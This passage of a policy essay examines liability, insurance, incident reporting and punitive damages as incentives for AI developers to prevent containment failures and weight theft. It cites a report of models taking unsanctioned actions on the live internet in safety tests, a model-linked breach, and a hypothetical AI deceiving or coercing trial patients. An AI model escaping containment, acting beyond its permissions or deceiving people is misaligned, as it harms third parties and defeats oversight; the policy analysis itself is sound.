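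Article 4A generally stops American banks from using a contractual liability cap to avoid refunding unauthorised transfers, and legislators could easily apply the same principle to AI developers. This would protect only customers, since the cap does not bind people who have not signed the contract.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents that harm a company's customers from those that harm other people. Companies have a reason to prevent the first kind because customers can take their business elsewhere. That pressure is much weaker for the second kind, which includes most containment failures, because the people harmed are not customers who can leave. Trout adds that competition for market share can push developers to neglect safety.

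Investors may be a better source of discipline. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* called model failures a real investment risk because they could lead to legal liability and tighter regulation. But investors face that risk only if the liability and regulation exist. Shareholders also can't lose more than they invested, so they have the same reason as a judgment-proof company to ignore the worst outcomes.

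### Reasonable care against a state

Tesco Bank could have stopped the 2016 attack by blocking a type of payment it never meant to allow. AI developers also leave known gaps. A duty of reasonable care would require them to close those gaps, but not to withstand attacks by every intelligence agency.

Defending against states is harder because private spending may barely reduce the risk. Suppose the developer in the example already spends $250 million a year, and the remaining 0.5% risk comes from a state. If another $1 billion a year would reduce that risk to 0.4%, it would prevent only $50 million of expected harm. Even a developer that had to pay for all the harm would rightly refuse to spend the money. Liability therefore cannot make private defences sufficient against an attacker that no affordable defence could stop.

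Liability can still influence other decisions. A developer that expects to have to pay if its weights are stolen has a reason to keep fewer copies of them, give fewer people access, or delay training a model it cannot protect. Strict liability gives a stronger incentive to delay than negligence does, if the developer can pay.

Reasonable care against a state attacker could therefore mean taking the precautions a well-run private company can take, asking the government for help with the rest, and reporting a theft immediately. Government agencies may be able to provide intelligence on attackers or vet staff at much lower cost than a developer could. But liability would do little to make the agencies more careful. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) notes that the law shields many governments from lawsuits and that officials respond more to politics than to damages.

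Insurance for attacks by states is also uncertain. CSIS describes a dispute over about $1.4 billion of cover between the drug company Merck and its insurers after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, but they lost on appeal in 2023 and settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. An insurer might make the same argument if a foreign government stole model weights.

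Containment failures do not raise this problem. The developer chooses which model to test, what tools to give it and how to isolate it, so a court can compare the precautions with a danger the developer itself created.

### Supervisors, standards and loss records

Banks have detailed security standards, long records of losses, and supervisors with access to their systems. AI developers have little of this, but a liability rule can start working without all of it.

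| Rule | What it needs first |
|---|---|
| **Strict liability** | Proof of what the model did, and a way to measure the harm |
| **Negligence** | The same proof, plus a standard of care and evidence of what the developer did |
| **Fines for weak security** | A standard, and inspectors with access |
| **Insurance that rewards good security** | Access, and some way to estimate losses |

Strict liability for containment failures could therefore start without agreed standards, as long as developers had to keep logs and tell victims what their models had done. For negligence, courts could start with the basic precautions that experts already agree on and develop the standard from there. This is easier if a regulator has issued guidance, as American bank regulators had before the thefts from Patco.

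Fines need more preparation. Regulators that cannot inspect developers will punish only the failures that become public, so they should have the power to inspect them before fines increase. Where standards are unsettled, a regulator could start by fining developers for breaking basic rules or their own promises, and address harder questions later.

Insurers have the least information to draw on. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) explains that they lack reliable data on AI incidents, and that even good records would poorly predict future losses because the technology changes so fast. Trout and colleagues propose using tests of models' behaviour instead, much as cyber insurers can use simulated attacks to judge a company's defences.

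According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs, or about 8%. An insurer would still need to know how often similar situations arise in practice and how much damage follows.

Private verifiers might provide some of the access that bank supervisors have. In June 2026 Connecticut authorised a pilot in which the state will license up to five organisations to check AI deployments, starting in July 2027. Participation is voluntary, and a successful check will count as evidence in lawsuits. CSIS prefers this to Illinois's audits because Illinois does not license its auditors. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, sponsored the CSIS paper. The pilot covers the use of AI systems, so it may do little to protect model weights or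 contain models during internal tests.

Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on lawsuits while these institutions develop. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one, and see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers put other people at risk. The numerical example supports relying on liability for harms that a developer can pay for, and on regulation for larger ones.

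### Hidden incidents

Any penalty for a security failure also gives a firm a reason to hide the failure. An AI developer can hide an incident more easily than a bank can, because there may be no inspector to ask about it and the victim may not know whose model caused the harm.

Suppose a developer would owe D in damages if it reported an incident. If it stays silent, there is a chance d that others find out, and it then owes D plus a penalty P for hiding. Reporting is cheaper if

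P > D(1 − d)/d

In another invented example, if the damages are $50 million and the chance of discovery is 25%, the penalty for concealment must exceed $150 million to deter it. Larger damages therefore require larger penalties, or inspections that make discovery more likely.

Legislators could also protect firms that come forward. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes offering companies immunity from liability in return for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. Immunity has a serious drawback if someone has been harmed, because the victim then bears the loss instead of the company.

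Aviation limits this problem by focusing on near misses. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots and air traffic controllers, which receives tens of thousands of reports a year. It removes identifying details and gives people who report some protection from enforcement. CSIS proposes a similar voluntary system for AI incidents, and mandatory reporting of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Under such a system, a developer could safely report that a model had reached the internet and done nothing there, but would still have to compensate a company the model had attacked.

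CSIS also argues that firms can share information about AI incidents more freely than about ordinary security breaches, because a report of a false medical code does not help hackers. This argument is weaker for model escapes and weight theft, because a report on how they happened could help the next attacker. Developers would need to keep the technical details confidential until they had fixed the flaw.

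### Compliance on paper

Liability can also lead firms to spend money on evidence for their defence, as British banks did when they bought PIN hardware. An AI developer could similarly write long safety documents while leaving its test environments insecure.

Kierans and colleagues cite a more serious example from nuclear power, research which found that in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, formal compliance coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. They conclude that AI developers should document how they dealt with specific risks and trade-offs, not only that they followed procedures. Such records would help a court or an auditor, but a developer could write them for show too.

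Tests are harder to fake than paperwork. European supervisors require some banks to undergo simulated attacks on their live systems, and an AI regulator could require the same for the networks that hold model weights. It could also place a model in a developer's test environment and check whether the model can break out. Courts can also examine the security measures themselves, as the First Circuit did when it reviewed how Ocean Bank had set up its security software.

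### What insurers covered and excluded in 2026

Insurance can help pay for harms that a developer could not cover itself. But in 2026 many insurers were moving away from covering AI risks. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies on 1 January. More than 60 insurers applied for AI exclusions during the year. CSIS cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests by April.

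Some of the exclusions are very broad. Wording proposed by the insurer W.R. Berkley rules out any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose its cover over an accusation alone. AIG obtained permission for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to apply it. In July, eleven days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, the Insurance Services Office confirmed it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

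Many older insurance policies neither include nor exclude AI. Insurers call this silent coverage, and Trout and colleagues find that it accounts for most of the industry's exposure to AI agents. Because insurers have not priced the risk, a careful company pays the same premium as a careless one. Policyholders may also find out only after an incident whether they are covered.

New products offer explicit cover, but in small amounts:

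- **Companies that use AI:** Specialist insurers such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offer limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. AIUC requires its customers to meet a security and reliability standard, with outside tests every quarter.
- **Frontier developers:** OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to press reports. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports.

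The gap may shrink. Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, cited by CSIS, argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialised market will develop. Trout and colleagues think cover worth billions of dollars is possible by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data and standards. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and both forecasts concern ordinary business losses more than catastrophes.

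### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to carry enough insurance to pay victims. Weil proposes cover that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a talk announcement by Harvard College (2026). A small company with a dangerous model would then need more cover than a large company with a harmless one.

Insurance improves security only if the insurer charges developers with weak defences more or refuses to cover them. In the numerical example, suppose an insurer paid for all the harm to others and charged the same premium whatever the developer spent on security. The developer would count only its own $150 million loss and cut its spending from $40 million to $5 million. Victims would receive compensation, but failures would become five times as likely. If the premium instead reflected the risk, the developer would spend $250 million.

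Cyber insurers' record is not encouraging. According to CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found in a 2025 study that they competed on price and breadth of cover, and that they set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. Trout acknowledges other cases in which insurers encouraged box-checking or helped customers hide information.

Trout argues that an insurance requirement would work better if it applied only to a few leading developers and covered only catastrophic risks. Ideally, those developers would jointly own a single mutual insurer. It would not have to relax its standards to win customers from rivals, and its members would have a reason to watch one another because each would help pay for the others' failures. Trout would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurance company that it alone owns, since that leaves the whole risk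 with the same firm. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, although AIUC did not fund the research.

The members of a mutual insurer would be competitors, and they might agree on weak standards or use its inspections to learn each other's secrets. An independent board and a regulator with access to the insurer's findings could reduce both risks.

### Nuclear-style pooled cover

Nuclear power offers a precedent for larger losses. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the cost of an accident into layers. Each reactor operator carries private insurance, the industry pays into a second layer after a serious accident, and the federal government provides a third. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) explains that private insurers would not take on the risk alone and that the government did not want unlimited liability.

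In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes that frontier AI developers be strictly liable for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Their liability would be capped, they would have to carry insurance, and no other company would be liable for the same event. Victims would know whom to sue and would not need to prove carelessness.

According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues' later version would have a first layer of about $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Suppose the judgment-proof developer joined a scheme that could pay victims $15 billion on top of the developer's own $5 billion, and that the developer's contributions depended on how secure it was. The developer would then count a loss of $20 billion and raise its spending from $40 million to $100 million. That would be a large improvement but still below the best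 level, because the developer would not count the other $30 billion of harm.

A workable scheme needs a limit on liability, but victims or taxpayers must bear any losses above it. This weakens developers' incentives to prevent harm, as bankruptcy does. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap on nuclear liability helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the harm from an accident.

A pool of AI developers would also have far fewer members. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, so a $15 billion pool would cost their operators about $150 million per reactor. Six frontier developers would each owe $2.5 billion for a pool of the same size, perhaps just as the disaster was reducing their income.

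CSIS doubts that the nuclear model fits AI, because reactors are at known sites under one regulator, whereas a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. This objection is weaker for security failures, because a containment failure or theft of weights starts at one of a few developers, even if the harm then spreads. The law would still have to define which events count. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident", and the Merck case shows how long an argument over one clause can last.

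### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* instead proposes making AI companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages, which a court adds to ordinary compensation. A company would pay them when its model causes a smaller harm of a related kind, because a court cannot collect damages after a catastrophe that destroys the company or kills everybody.

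In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces patients into joining. Some become ill and sue. The system's behaviour suggests that its developer could not control it, and the result might have been much worse. If releasing the system had created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer would owe a millionth of the value of that loss, divided among the injured patients.

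Each victim's share of the punitive damages would be

S = N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A)

where

- **N** is the expected harm that no court could make the company pay for
- **C_P** is the victim's ordinary compensation
- **C_T** is the total compensable harm expected from the company's conduct
- **E_P** measures how closely the victim's type of injury is linked to the catastrophic risk: if precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve that risk, it equals 1
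- **E_A** is the average of this measure over all the compensable harms.

The judgment-proof developer, for example, spends $40 million and has a 2% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, of which it can pay $5 billion. N is 2% of the unpaid $45 billion, or $900 million. Suppose the developer's model has attacked a company that is owed $10 million, or 5% of the $200 million in total compensable harm, and this type of attack is twice as closely linked to the catastrophic risk as the average. The company would receive punitive damages of $900 million × 0.05 × 2, or $90 million. The developer can afford this, and it can reduce such awards by making a catastrophe less likely.

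Estimating N is the greatest difficulty. Weil suggests testing whether a model could cause particular catastrophes and how likely it would be to do so. But the award is proportional to the estimate, so a jury that overestimated the risk tenfold would award ten times too much. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, so Weil's proposal would probably require new legislation.

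Developers might also learn to prevent the small incidents without reducing the large risk. Weil concedes this in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and argues that the formula should give heavy weight to how closely each type of harm is linked to catastrophe, so that developers would save little by preventing only incidents with a weak link. The result would then depend even more on a link that nobody yet knows how to measure well.

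The proposal suits containment failures best. The Hugging Face breach was a near miss in Weil's sense, because it caused limited losses but revealed a weakness that could have led to much more damage. A victim such as Hugging Face may prefer not to sue, but the law could let a state attorney general bring the claim.

Stealing a model's weights may not produce a near miss of this kind. If a thief copies a model and quietly keeps it for two years, the thief injures nobody in that time, so no victim can sue. Weil accepts that punitive damages cannot prevent catastrophes that come without warning.
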